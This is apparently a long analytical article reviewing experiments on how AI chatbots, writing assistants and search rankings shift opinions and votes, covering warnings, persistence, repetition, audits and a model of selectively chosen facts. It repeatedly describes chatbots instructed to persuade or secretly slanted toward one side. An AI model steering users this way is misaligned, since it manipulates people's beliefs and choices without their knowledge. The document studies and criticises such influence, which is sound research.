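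The chatbot in this experiment defended the expert consensus and was instructed to stay truthful, so the warning made people less likely to correct a mistake. A warning can reduce persuasion without making people better judges of what they read. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning had no significant effect on general trust in AI, which is encouraging, but they did not test it on a chatbot that was correcting false beliefs.

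### Why might writers be harder to protect?

One possible reason is that the search alerts were more specific. They named the favoured candidate and appeared next to the results, while the writers were warned before or after the task. Epstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Ludolph and colleagues on searches about vaccination, in which general warnings about misleading information had little or no effect unless clear factual information came with them. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings may need to appear alongside the biased suggestions to work.

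The chatbot results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Orchinik and Rand's general warning came before the conversation and still worked. In their second experiment, it reduced the movement in opinion by 3.2 points, compared with 3.5 for a version that also revealed which side the chatbot would take. DiGiuseppe and Robison, by contrast, found that partisan warnings weakened persuasion more than a notice about bias in general. But that notice also mentioned that AI companies try to correct the bias, which may have reassured people.

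A warning may be easier to use against a chatbot that openly disagrees, because the user can see which claims to resist. A writing assistant's suggestion continues the user's own sentence, and the user has to judge it while working out what to say next. If people partly persuade themselves by writing, knowing that the assistant was biased would not undo the thinking they had already done. Search users could also find pages supporting the other candidate further down the list, while the biased assistant offered only one side.

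The timing of the opinion questions could also explain some of the difference. Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded opinions weeks before the writing task, so warned participants could not easily remember their earlier answers and stick to them, the way participants in the chatbot and search experiments could.

A single experiment could test most of these explanations. Researchers would record people's opinions weeks in advance, then give everyone the same one-sided arguments, either in a conversation or as suggestions during writing. In each format, some people would get no warning, some a general warning beforehand, and some a label on every argument naming the side it supported. If the general warning protected people in conversations but not people writing, the format would matter. If only the labels protected writers, the earlier warning would have been too vague or too far from the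 suggestions. If the general warning failed in conversations as well, it might have seemed to work in the earlier chatbot experiments because people were repeating a recent answer.

### Labels, source links and showing both sides

In *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (Wu, Draws and colleagues, 2023), 203 people with strong opinions searched for pages on atheism, school uniforms or intellectual property rights. Some saw a label on each result marking it as for, against or neutral. People who saw labels clicked on a wider range of viewpoints, but the researchers found no systematic change in opinion. Biased rankings seem to influence people without firm views the most, so these participants may have needed little protection.

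The labels came from software that scored 0.72 on new pages, where 1 is perfect classification. Wu and colleagues showed participants only pages that the software had classified correctly. Real users would also see wrong labels, which could steer them away from a balanced page or make a slanted one look neutral.

Labeling a text as AI-generated is easier to do accurately, but the label gives no information about the text's slant. In the 2026 test described earlier, such labels did not meaningfully change how persuasive a chatbot was.

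Source links let people check an answer, but they can also make it look more reliable than it is. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though existing doubts may have led them to check. The study did not measure whether people adopted the views in the answers.

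Another option is to train people to spot bias. In *Enhancing Media Literacy* (2024), people who practised on news text with the biased sentences labelled were later better at finding biased sentences in unlabelled text, by about half a standard deviation in one comparison. But the 2015 and 2017 ranking studies give little reason to assume that people who can spot bias will also resist it.

There is little evidence on whether showing both sides protects people. In the small 2026 discussion experiment described earlier, a chatbot that gave both sides changed fewer people's opinions than one that always disagreed. But a change of opinion after hearing both sides does not necessarily mean that the protection failed. *From SERPs to Sound* compared slanted search pages and podcasts with neutral ones, but the slanted versions had no detectable effect on attitudes, so the experiment could not show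 whether neutral material prevents such an effect.

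## Do the shifts last, and do they occur outside experiments?

A shift measured minutes after a search matters outside the experiment only if it lasts until people act on it or later searches renew it. It also has to persist despite what else people know and read, and the systems people use have to be slanted. Researchers have tested persistence fairly well for chatbots but hardly at all for search rankings. In the main chatbot follow-ups, more than half of the shift in attitudes disappeared within a month, though a small part remained after about ten months. Nobody has directly measured how many votes search rankings moved in a real election, and the best-known estimates look too high even judging by the experiments behind them.

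### How long the shifts last

The search ranking experiments provide no evidence of how long the shifts last. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, call this an especially important limitation of their work. The writing-assistant experiments also provide no evidence on duration. Almost all the follow-up measurements come from experiments with chatbots, mostly ones told to persuade.

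| Who did the persuading | Time until follow-up | Share of the immediate effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, on UK political issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chatbots, on election candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| Newer models, on UK policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Human persuaders, on the same policies | 5 to 10 months | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |

The first row comes from the 19-model study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The second comes from Lin and colleagues' election experiments, as reported in a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. If that share applies to the likely Trump voters who moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, about 1.3 points of that shift would have remained a month later.

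*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up. In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone who had taken part, and 2,782 people, about two thirds of those in the three attitude studies, rated the policies again. For most of them, about ten months had passed. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on the 100-point scale (95% range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4.

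Most of the fading seems to happen early. If an effect kept shrinking to 40% of its size every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months. The one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the shift lasts much longer than the rest.

The researchers argue that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This seems right about the 1.9 points that lasted, but the other 11 points could have been real persuasion that wore off, or answers that reflected the conversation people had just finished. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that one conversation with a chatbot that challenged partisan expectations reduced polarisation at first, but most of the effects had weakened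 by the follow-up. Its researchers say that either explanation would fit.

Two studies suggest that the shifts can last longer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the fall in people's belief in conspiracy theories had not faded after two months. This may be because a conspiracy theory depends on a few factual claims, and someone who has seen them refuted has less reason to believe it again. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) measured moral judgments again after about two weeks, but only 47 people completed that follow-up, and two weeks is a short time for calling a change "lasting".

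How long a shift needs to last to matter depends on the decision. In the charity experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans*, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average than a control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. When the same people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither group differed detectably from the control group, but the charity still had the money from the first round. Likewise, a change of mind that lasts a week could alter a vote if it happens just before the election, but would probably be irrelevant if it happened months earlier.

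### Does repetition add up?

Real users might see similarly slanted results many times, and repetition could make up for the fading of the shifts. Epstein, Newland and Tang tested this in three experiments with 1,488 Americans.

The search experiment took place in May 2016, with Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton as the candidates. Participants said they had not decided how to vote, but they rated their familiarity with both candidates at about 8 out of 10. Some searched Kadoodle once, while others searched three times and stated their preference after each search. The slant stayed the same across searches, and the second and third mixed new pages with some from earlier searches.

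The other two experiments, from 2024, used the candidates in Australia's 2019 election, whom participants had barely heard of. In one, people read three batches of 14 posts on an imitation of X (formerly Twitter), and two posts in each batch were alerts with bad news about one candidate. In the other, people chose two questions from a list of five to ask the imitation voice assistant, and did this three times.

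The paper reports only vote manipulation power (VMP), but its percentages and test statistics together determine the underlying counts. The table shows the share of people who chose the favoured candidate, calculated from those counts.

| | People who saw slanted content | Before | After one exposure | After two | After three | Final VMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 176 | 47.7% | 54.5% | 57.4% | 58.5% | 22.6% |
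| Posts on X | 322 | 51.2% | 76.7% | 82.9% | 86.6% | 69.1% |
| Spoken answers | 318 | 46.2% | 79.6% | 88.4% | 91.8% | 98.6% |

Epstein and colleagues describe the effects of repetition as additive, though each exposure added much less than the one before. The first exposure accounted for 63% to 73% of the final shift in all three experiments. After the third search, only two more of the 176 people preferred the candidate the results favored. With the spoken answers, the shift slowed partly because few people were left to persuade. That can't explain the slowdown in the search experiment, where more than 40% still preferred the other candidate.

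The researchers also report that three searches had a significantly larger effect than one, with a VMP of 22.6% compared with 11.5%. But their test treats VMP as the share of participants who shifted, which it isn't. The counts imply a net gain of 19 out of 176 people after three searches, compared with 11 out of 176 in the group that searched once. The difference is 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% range from about −2 to 11, so chance could explain it. Better evidence comes from within the group that searched three times, where the average shift on the 11-point preference scale grew from 0.40 after the first search to 0.60 after the third, a statistically significant increase.

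Participants completed all three rounds one after another, so the design was closer to one long session than to months of ordinary use. They had no time to forget what they had read and got no outside news between rounds. The search task resembles looking for information, but the X task resembles it much less, because the damaging alerts appeared among unrelated posts while people were trying to find out which candidate would protect Australia better. The voice assistant answered only questions the researchers had written, about politicians on whom participants had almost no other information.

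### Learning a machine's bias

People can also pick up a bias from a system that gives them no arguments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. The average was sadder in exactly half the sets, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it exaggerated the error, answering "sad" 65% of the time.

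Another 50 people did the task with this program. In each round they gave their own answer, saw the program's, and could then change theirs. Over 300 rounds, their first answers drifted toward the program's, from 49.9% "sad" before working with it to 61.4% in the last block of rounds. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift. A slight human bias had become a larger bias in the program, which then biased new people.

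In a second task, people estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was travelling to the right. One algorithm overstated the share by about 25 points. After 30 rounds with it, people's estimates had drifted about 2 points in the same direction, and in a longer version the bias reached 5 points. Working with an accurate algorithm improved their accuracy by a similar amount, but people believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

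Neither task is much like looking something up. People have no prior opinion about a cloud of dots, the algorithm gives no reasons, and getting a verdict after every round is more like training than reading. Glickman and Sharot also point out that it may be sensible to adjust towards a program one believes is better at the task.

Their third experiment is closer to everyday information. When asked for photographs of financial managers, the image generator Stable Diffusion produced white men 85% of the time. Participants had to pick the person most likely to be a financial manager from six people of different races and sexes. They picked a white man in 32% of rounds before seeing the generated images and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the figure went from 28% to 27%. Participants could have learned something false from the images about who does this job, but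 they hadn't looked for the images and saw them for only a second and a half at a time. The researchers did not test whether any of these biases lasted.

### What people already know and choose to read

The 2016 search experiment fits the earlier evidence that prior knowledge limits the effect of a ranking. One slanted search moved a net 6 to 7% of people between Trump and Clinton, compared with 18.6% for the unfamiliar Australian candidates in the large online study. Chatbots show a similar pattern. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that their effect on a Massachusetts ballot measure reached double digits on a 100-point scale, well above the 3.9 points for Harris.

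Voters also have other sources. Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?*, a commentary on the Indian experiment, points out that not all voters use search engines to learn about candidates, and that newspapers have long slanted their coverage and endorsed politicians. Epstein and colleagues reasonably argue that a campaign can respond to a hostile newspaper through a friendly one but can't respond to a ranking, because only the search company controls the order. This makes a slanted ranking more troubling than a slanted newspaper, but it doesn't show how much a ranking still influences people who have also watched television, talked to their families and read the newspaper.

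Users also influence their own results by what they type. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested this in 21 studies on subjects such as caffeine, nuclear energy and crime. People's beliefs affected their search terms, so someone who suspected that caffeine was harmful would tend to ask about its risks. Search engines and chatbots gave narrow answers to these narrow questions, and people changed their minds less than they would have after seeing broader information. Prompting users to correct for this had limited success. Changing the system to return broader results worked better.

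Most ranking experiments remove the influence of people's own search terms. In the 2016 search experiment, Kadoodle's search bar already contained both candidates' names, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that such a neutral query may have made people trust the results more and enlarged the effect. Outside the experiment, Trump and Clinton supporters might have typed different queries. Narrow queries would then mostly keep each group where it started, which is a different problem from a search engine moving both groups towards the same candidate. The outcome would still depend on the system, because the company decides how literally it interprets a narrow query.

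People choose which search results to click. In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news* (2023), Robertson, Green and colleagues recorded what Google showed people around the 2018 and 2020 US elections, what they clicked, and what else they read online. The news people chose was more partisan, and more often unreliable, than the news in their search results. Ronald Robertson also co-wrote the original 2015 ranking study, so he was not inclined to dismiss the influence of search engines. The finding suggests that Google was not the main source of partisan news in these people's reading. The study can't rule out that the results affected them, because it did not vary the results and it classified news by source, not by what each article said.

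Outside experiments, people also have to be willing to talk to a chatbot about politics. The conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans* lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers doubt that this would be easy to reproduce with unpaid participants. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real politics. They could be larger or smaller there. Knowing about the attempt probably made some participants resist it, as the research on warnings suggests, but a real voter who recognized such an attempt could also close the chat.

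### How one-sided are real systems?

In Kadoodle's slanted rankings, all or nearly all of the first page of results favored one candidate. The audits described here found no slant this extreme in the real systems they examined.

Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing partisan audience bias within Google Search*, collected results pages from the computers of 187 people after Trump's inauguration. They scored each website by whether Democrats or Republicans were more likely to share it. They found little sign that Google matched results to people's politics. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, so the ranking itself moved the average slightly to the right. The lean also varied with the search term. This audit and the 2023 study predate Google's AI Overviews, and the audits described earlier checked the overviews' sources but not their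 slant.

Epstein's group reached a different conclusion about Google. In an essay for ProMarket, Epstein (2018) describes a monitoring project that saved 13,207 election-related searches in the months before the 2016 election, along with the 98,044 web pages they linked to. The results favoured Clinton, especially on Google, in all ten positions on the first page.

The two projects could both be right because they measured different things. One scored websites by their audience, and the other looked for bias towards a candidate during a campaign. But a lean in all ten positions isn't obviously an effect of ranking. If most of what reputable outlets published in 2016 was more favourable to Clinton than to Trump, a search engine that ranked those outlets highly regardless of politics would have produced the same pattern. The experiments that found large effects compared opposite orders of the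 same pages, so they don't directly show the effect of a results page with a moderate lean from top to bottom.

The closest thing to an audit of ordinary chatbot use is Aldahoul and colleagues' test with real users' political questions. Most replies came out as neutral, and most of the rest as liberal-leaning. This lean is consistent, but far milder than the slant of a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for one side. A company could add such an instruction at any time, so the persuasion experiments remain relevant to what could happen.

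### Did rankings move votes in real elections?

In the ProMarket essay, Epstein argues that Google has probably been determining the outcomes of more than 25% of the world's national elections for several years. He starts from experiments in which slanted rankings shifted undecided voters, most of whom did not notice the slant. Google handles about 90% of searches in most countries, and Epstein thinks people trust its rankings because every simple factual search puts the right answer at the top. By this reasoning, slanted results would move large numbers of undecided voters in one direction, enough to settle a close election, and leave no record.

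The argument does not require anyone at Google to intend this. In August 2019, Trump wrote on Twitter that Google had "manipulated" up to 16 million votes for Clinton in 2016. Clinton replied that the study was "debunked" and based on 21 undecided voters. Epstein answered both in a series of posts, collected in the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology's *EPSTEIN TWEETSTORM August 20, 2019* (2019). He said he had never claimed that Google manipulated the election deliberately, and that the right range was 2.6 million to 10.4 million undecided voters. He based that range on the slant he had measured in the 13,207 saved searches. He responded to Clinton by citing the places that had published his work or invited him to speak, which doesn't address her point about the number of voters. The number of searches doesn't address it either, because a few people can make many searches.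 But a small panel could reveal a slant if Google showed nearly everyone the same results.

A May 2016 experiment by Epstein's own group provides a check on those numbers, because it used the same two candidates and undecided participants. Three heavily slanted searches moved a net 10.8% of them. At that rate, persuading 2.6 million people would take about 24 million undecided voters, all searching for the candidates and seeing results as one-sided as Kadoodle's. Persuading 10.4 million would take about 96 million, or 70% of the roughly 137 million people who voted. If the estimates refer to the gap between the candidates rather than the number of people persuaded, the voters needed fall by half, to about 12 million and 48 million.

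No experiment has tested repetition over months, so six months of slanted results may have shifted people more than three searches did, as Epstein could argue. But the third search in the experiment added very little, real results were probably less slanted than Kadoodle's, and the chatbot follow-ups suggest that much of an early shift would have faded by November. The lower figure would need generous assumptions, and the upper one seems implausible.

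A later estimate concerns three California congressional districts that Democrats won in 2018. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left*, Epstein and a co-author tracked 47,300 searches by dozens of undecided voters. Mainstream outlets such as the Los Angeles Times and The New York Times dominated the Google results, while Yahoo and Bing more often showed deeply conservative sites such as Breitbart. Epstein used a model of how slanted results affect voters to project that Google's results had persuaded 35,455 undecided people to vote for a Democrat.

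That number is reported to the single voter, but the searches recorded only what people saw, and how many were persuaded was estimated with a model. Such a projection multiplies an estimated slant by an effect measured in experiments and by a number of undecided voters, so an error in any of the three changes the result by the same proportion.

Critics have disputed each of these numbers. Safiya Noble, who studies search engines at UCLA, responded to the slant finding by objecting to the idea that Google should balance large professional newsrooms with "disinformation sites". Epstein replied that Breitbart's large readership should earn it a more prominent place. Counting links can't settle their disagreement about what an unbiased ranking would look like, because rankings by readership and by reliability would each look biased by the other's standard. Google calls Epstein's methods flawed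 and says it ranks pages by timeliness, relevance and authority, without regard to politics.

Ramesh Srinivasan of UCLA questioned how many undecided people use Google to decide how to vote. Brookings raised the same question about search engines in general, and added that Epstein and Robertson assumed the effect was equally strong for every undecided voter.

An experiment's average shift can give the right total for an electorate even if some people shift a lot and others not at all, but only if the participants resemble the voters, and they probably don't. Researchers paid participants to search, gave them up to 15 minutes, and measured their preferences immediately afterward. An undecided voter who pays little attention to politics may never search for the candidates, and one who searches a lot may have other sources that weaken the effect.

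In a 2025 response to some of their critics, Epstein and colleagues noted that several of the criticisms had not been peer reviewed, and said that whether search results are politically biased was beyond the scope of their paper. They also argued that single-exposure experiments may have underestimated the real effect. That last argument is fair, but it only concerns how strongly a biased search engine could influence people. Estimating how many votes have already moved also requires measuring how biased search results are.

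Zweig, who objected to VMP and the win-margin formula, accepts that an effect of 2% to 4% would still matter in elections as close as many American ones, but considers it less worrying in European countries with several parties. Epstein's group has since built a much larger monitoring system. By March 2025 it was collecting what online platforms showed to more than 16,000 registered voters in all 50 US states, and had saved more than 120 million items. Epstein and colleagues wrote that they could not yet say exactly how much similarly slanted content those voters were seeing.

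## Can the experiments tell steering from informing?

Someone who changes her mind after reading three true facts has been informed. If other facts would have changed it back, whoever chose those three has also steered her. Most of the experiments show that people's answers changed, and many show that the presentation caused the change, but few show whether people ended up closer to the conclusion that the full evidence supports.

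### Ten facts

Suppose the town wants to know whether closing its main street to cars would reduce injuries, and exactly ten facts are relevant. Five are evidence that it would, and five are evidence that it wouldn't. All ten are true and independent of one another, and each doubles the odds of the side it supports.

A reader who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1. Three facts in favour of the closure double the odds three times, to 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9, or 89%. A reader who sees all ten facts doubles the odds five times and halves them five times, ending at 50%.

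Now suppose a reader sees the same three facts but knows that whoever picked them wanted to support the closure and would have found three such facts whatever the truth. This reader should stay at 50% too. Evidence supports a claim only if people are more likely to see it when the claim is true than when it is false, and this reader would have seen three favourable facts either way.

In practice, such a reader should often change their belief a little, because a one-sided writer can't always find enough facts to support their side. Suppose each of the ten facts has a two-in-three chance of favouring whichever side is right. A writer looking for three facts in favour of the closure will find them 99.7% of the time if the closure would reduce injuries, and 70% of the time if it wouldn't. Seeing three such facts should then raise the reader's belief from 50% to about 59%, well short of 89%.

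The size of a shift can't show whether the reader was steered. If eight of the ten facts had favoured the closure, all ten would have raised the odds to 64 to 1, or 98%. The three facts would then have moved the first reader in the right direction, though not far enough. In an experiment, her shift from 50% to 89% would look the same in both cases.

People often fail to allow for how their information was selected. Enke, in *What You See Is All There Is*, found that a substantial fraction of participants estimated an average directly from the information in front of them, as if it were a fair sample. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* found the same error among novice investors and financial professionals, who treated advertised results as typical even though fund companies mostly advertise their better performers. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of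 information adequacy*, gave some of their 1,261 participants full information about a hypothetical situation and others about half of it. People with half the information tended to assume they had enough.

### What each design changes

The ranking experiments changed which pages people saw first but left every page available. In the example, this is like printing all ten facts with the five favourable ones at the top. A reader who finishes the list stays at 50%, while a reader who stops after the first three reaches 89%.

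Opposite rankings of the same pages can reveal steering even when nobody knows the right answer. In the large online study of Australian candidates, 70% of people who saw the ranking favouring Julia Gillard chose her, compared with 33% of those who saw the ranking favouring Tony Abbott. The two groups were comparable, so if everyone had read all thirty pages, about the same share of each group would presumably have chosen Gillard. Whatever that share is, at least one group ended up about 19 points or more away from it. The rankings almost certainly steered some people, although the experiment can't show which ranking steered more.

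The same reasoning applies to one-sided AI summaries. Xu and colleagues' summaries of benefits and harms drew on the same results page but moved attitudes in opposite directions. The summaries differed in both the facts they omitted and their wording, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the shift. An experiment that compares one persuasive chatbot with no conversation reveals less about steering, because the chatbot may have led people to the view they would have reached from the full evidence.

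The 2026 writing study used a static list to test whether the arguments alone explained the shift, but that list was also one-sided. Even if it had moved people as far as the assistant's suggestions did, those people could have been in the same position as the reader with three facts. To test for steering, the researchers would also need a list of the best arguments from both sides.

### Missing designs

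A useful experiment would hold the facts fixed and vary only the wording. Everyone would read an AI answer containing all ten facts in the same order. One version might say that injuries "fell by a fifth" after a similar closure, and another that they "continued at four fifths of the earlier rate". Any difference in belief would come from framing. Researchers have done this with survey questions, but the main experiments on AI summaries and writing assistants described here changed the facts or arguments as well.

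The other gap is that most of the studies measured attitudes or votes. Whether someone has moved closer to the truth is easiest to judge when the question has a known answer, as in Pogacar and colleagues' study of medical treatments. Mostly correct results raised students' accuracy by 22 points and mostly incorrect ones lowered it by 20, so the students seem to have followed bad results about as readily as good ones. An attitude scale would have recorded two similar shifts without showing that one had informed people and the other had misled them.

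Researchers could also ask for the probability of a future event, such as a fall in injuries next year, and later score the forecasts. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The reader at 89% scores 0.01 if injuries fall and 0.79 if they don't. Because the full evidence is evenly split, her expected score is 0.40, so reading three true facts has made her forecast worse.

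A simpler addition would be to show people the missing facts afterwards. If the reader returns to 50%, the selection steered her. If she stays at 89% after reading all ten facts, she is giving the first three too much weight.

### Order or content?

Order makes no difference to a reader who weighs all ten facts correctly, because doubling and halving give the same result in any sequence. For real readers, a ranking could change which pages they read, or it could make them give a page more weight because it came first. Draws and colleagues showed everyone five results for each side in an experiment meant to isolate the extra weight given to early pages.

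It only partly did so, because participants opened an average of 2.3 pages. About 55% opened the first result, and roughly 15% opened each result from the sixth down. Most people had therefore read closer to three facts than ten, apart from what they learned from the titles and short descriptions.

The researchers ignored the direction of attitude change in their main analysis but reported it in an exploratory one. In the table, positive numbers mean movement towards the proposal on a seven-point scale.

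| Bias in the order | Supporting share of opened pages: supporting side first / opposing side first | Average change in attitude: supporting side first / opposing side first |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 53% / 49% | +0.13 / +0.11 |
| Moderate | 66% / 44% | +0.21 / +0.04 |
| Extreme | 74% / 32% | +0.50 / −0.17 |

With the most biased order, the two groups moved apart by 0.67 points, or about half a standard deviation (p = 0.01). The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it would not have met the stricter threshold of 0.006 they set for their planned tests. But the gap between the groups' attitudes grew with the gap in what they opened, as one would expect if rankings work by changing what people read.

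Two other results suggest that content matters more than order. People who opened a higher share of supporting pages tended to become more supportive (r = 0.34). Among the 77 people who read equal numbers of pages from each side, which side came first made no detectable difference. If people gave extra weight to higher-ranked pages, a difference should have appeared in this group.

Neither result is conclusive. People chose which pages to open, so growing sympathy for one side could have led them to open more of its pages. A comparison of 77 people also has a margin of error of roughly 0.6 points, almost as large as the 0.67-point gap.

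If this explanation is right, a ranking mostly selects which pages people read before they stop early. These people respond to what the pages say, but they have read an unrepresentative sample. Showing a balanced first page, as Draws and colleagues suggest, should then remove much of the effect.

### What a high rank tells people

People may stop near the top because going further takes effort, or because they expect the best results to come first. Smith, Ralph and colleagues (2019), in *Loading… loading… The influence of download time on information search*, point out that moving an item down a list both makes it slower to find and signals lower quality. Their experiments suggest that the delay alone can matter. The researchers set the loading times of videos, and people more often abandoned or avoided those that took longer to load.

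How people should treat what they read on the top page depends on why they opened it. If they chose it for convenience, they have no particular reason to think it typical of the rest, but if they believe it has the best evidence, they may see no need to look further.

*Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* (Fong, Natan and Pantle, 2024) used an imaginary shop to separate effort from belief. In each of ten rounds, 961 people chose one of ten products. Every product was worth the sum of two bonuses, one visible in the list and one hidden until they clicked on the product. Each click cost a point, and the researchers converted points into real money at the end.

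Two groups saw the products in random order, but only one of them knew it was random. For the rest, products with high hidden bonuses tended to come first, and people had to discover this themselves.

People who knew the order was random still clicked more on the top products. Fong and colleagues attribute this to the effort of looking further, including the attention it takes, because beliefs about quality can't easily explain it. People shown the informative ranking favoured the top products even more. For that group, the researchers attribute 35% of the difference in clicks between first and tenth place to effort and 65% to beliefs about the hidden bonus.

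Those beliefs developed during the experiment. All the groups behaved similarly in the first round, and people who didn't know their order was random behaved much like those who did. So participants don't seem to have arrived with a strong assumption that the top of any list is best. They might still assume this about Google, which many of them would have used for years.

The balance between effort and belief probably varies with the setting. *The Effects of Ads on Beliefs and Implications for Consumer Search* used another simulated shop and found that display ads changed people's beliefs about a product's price and quality even when the text revealed neither. But most of the ads' effect came from making the product more visible.

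Epstein and two colleagues argue that people learn to trust top results from everyday searches. In a paper included in his Senate testimony, they report that 86% of the queries in a list of the 100 most common search terms simply led to facts or particular websites. The right answer to such a search is usually at the top, so people are repeatedly rewarded for clicking there. The researchers think people carry this habit over to questions with no simple answer.

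In one experiment, 551 American voters used Kadoodle to answer five factual questions, such as the capital of Lesotho. For the "high-trust" group, the first result always had the right answer. For the "low-trust" group, the answer could be anywhere except the first two results. Both groups then searched for information about David Cameron and Ed Miliband.

The analysis focused on the 355 people who had answered all five questions correctly. Their votes shifted towards the favoured candidate by 34.6% in the high-trust group and 17.1% in the low-trust group. These figures are probably vote manipulation power, not shares of voters. If so, briefly changing where the right answers appeared halved the effect.

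The comparison has two weaknesses. People in the low-trust group had to look further to answer every question, so those who succeeded may have been more persistent than those in the high-trust group. The training may also have taught them to read further down the search results. They would then have seen more pages supporting the other candidate, which could have reduced the shift even if they trusted each page as much as before.

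### Is it a mistake to trust a high rank?

There is a good case that following a search ranking is reasonable. In Fong and colleagues' experiment, people with the informative ranking earned an average of 68.4 points per round, compared with 67.2 for those who knew the order was random. Real search engines also tend to put useful pages first, and anyone who ignored their rankings would waste a lot of time. The ranking experiments made a normally useful signal misleading without telling participants, so those who followed it weren't necessarily reasoning poorly. If a search engine usually puts the strongest evidence first, whichever side it supports, then seeing three facts for the same side at the top is a good reason to expect the rest to favor that side too.

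The counterargument is that a high rank can mean different things. The first result in a search for the capital of Lesotho usually answers the question. A page that ranks first for a politician's name may be relevant, popular or authoritative, but that doesn't make the politician it favours a better choice.

Voters also get little of the feedback that helps shoppers correct misplaced trust. In a second experiment with 3,533 people, Fong and colleagues changed some of the rankings partway through without telling participants. For one group, the ranking switched from an informative order to a random one. In the first round after the switch, that group clicked the top product about as often as people whose ranking was still informative, and 50% more often than people who knew the order was random. The group adjusted over several rounds, because people learned what a product was worth each time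 they clicked on one.

This learning would limit the harm from a manipulated ranking. The researchers simulated a shop that starts putting the two worst products at the top. Shoppers who learned from experience lost 0.84% of the value they got from shopping. A model that attributed their whole preference for top products to effort, and so assumed no learning, predicted a loss of 3.3%. Voters can't easily learn this way, because nobody tells them after an election whom they would have chosen with full information.

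It seems sensible to use rank as a guide to which pages are worth opening, but not as evidence about which side of a dispute is right. Readers can be steered without making a mistake, though. If a search engine has been reliable for years, even careful users have good reason to trust it, and its owner could steer them by starting to slant the results.

### What would a neutral answer look like?

Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024) argue in *Responsible Opinion Formation on Debated Topics in Web Search* that search engines are not merely neutral tools, because they act as gatekeepers to information. Neutrality is even harder for a short AI answer, which has to leave out most of the evidence. Calling such an answer slanted requires a standard for what it should have included.

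One standard is balance, which gives each side equal space. If the ten facts split evenly, an answer with two facts from each side correctly leaves the reader at 50%. If eight of the ten favour the closure, the same answer still leaves her at 50%, although all ten would take her to 98%.

An answer that reflected the balance of evidence would do better. If it gave four facts for the closure and one against, the reader would reach 89% confidence. Adding that eight of the ten known facts favour the closure could bring her closer to 98%. But someone has to judge how strong each fact is, and people who disagree about the closure may also disagree about those judgments. Evidence about injuries also can't settle whether a safer street is worth the loss of trade to local shops.

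For questions of value like that one, the best standard may be what the user herself would conclude after seeing all the evidence and thinking it over. A shopkeeper and a cyclist could reasonably reach different conclusions from the same facts. Nobody can observe this considered judgement directly, and a chatbot that tries to guess it may end up telling people what they want to hear. Hewitt and colleagues approximated it for groups by using the changes of opinion among citizens who had read balanced material and discussed it, and they compared the effects of chatbots with those changes.

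The choice of standard can change how we interpret a result. Xu and colleagues compared their AI summaries with a page that had four results on benefits and four on harms. The summary of raw milk's benefits and the summary of its harms are both slanted by that standard. But if the medical evidence points mainly to harm, the summary of harms may have moved readers closer to that evidence, and the summary of benefits further from it.
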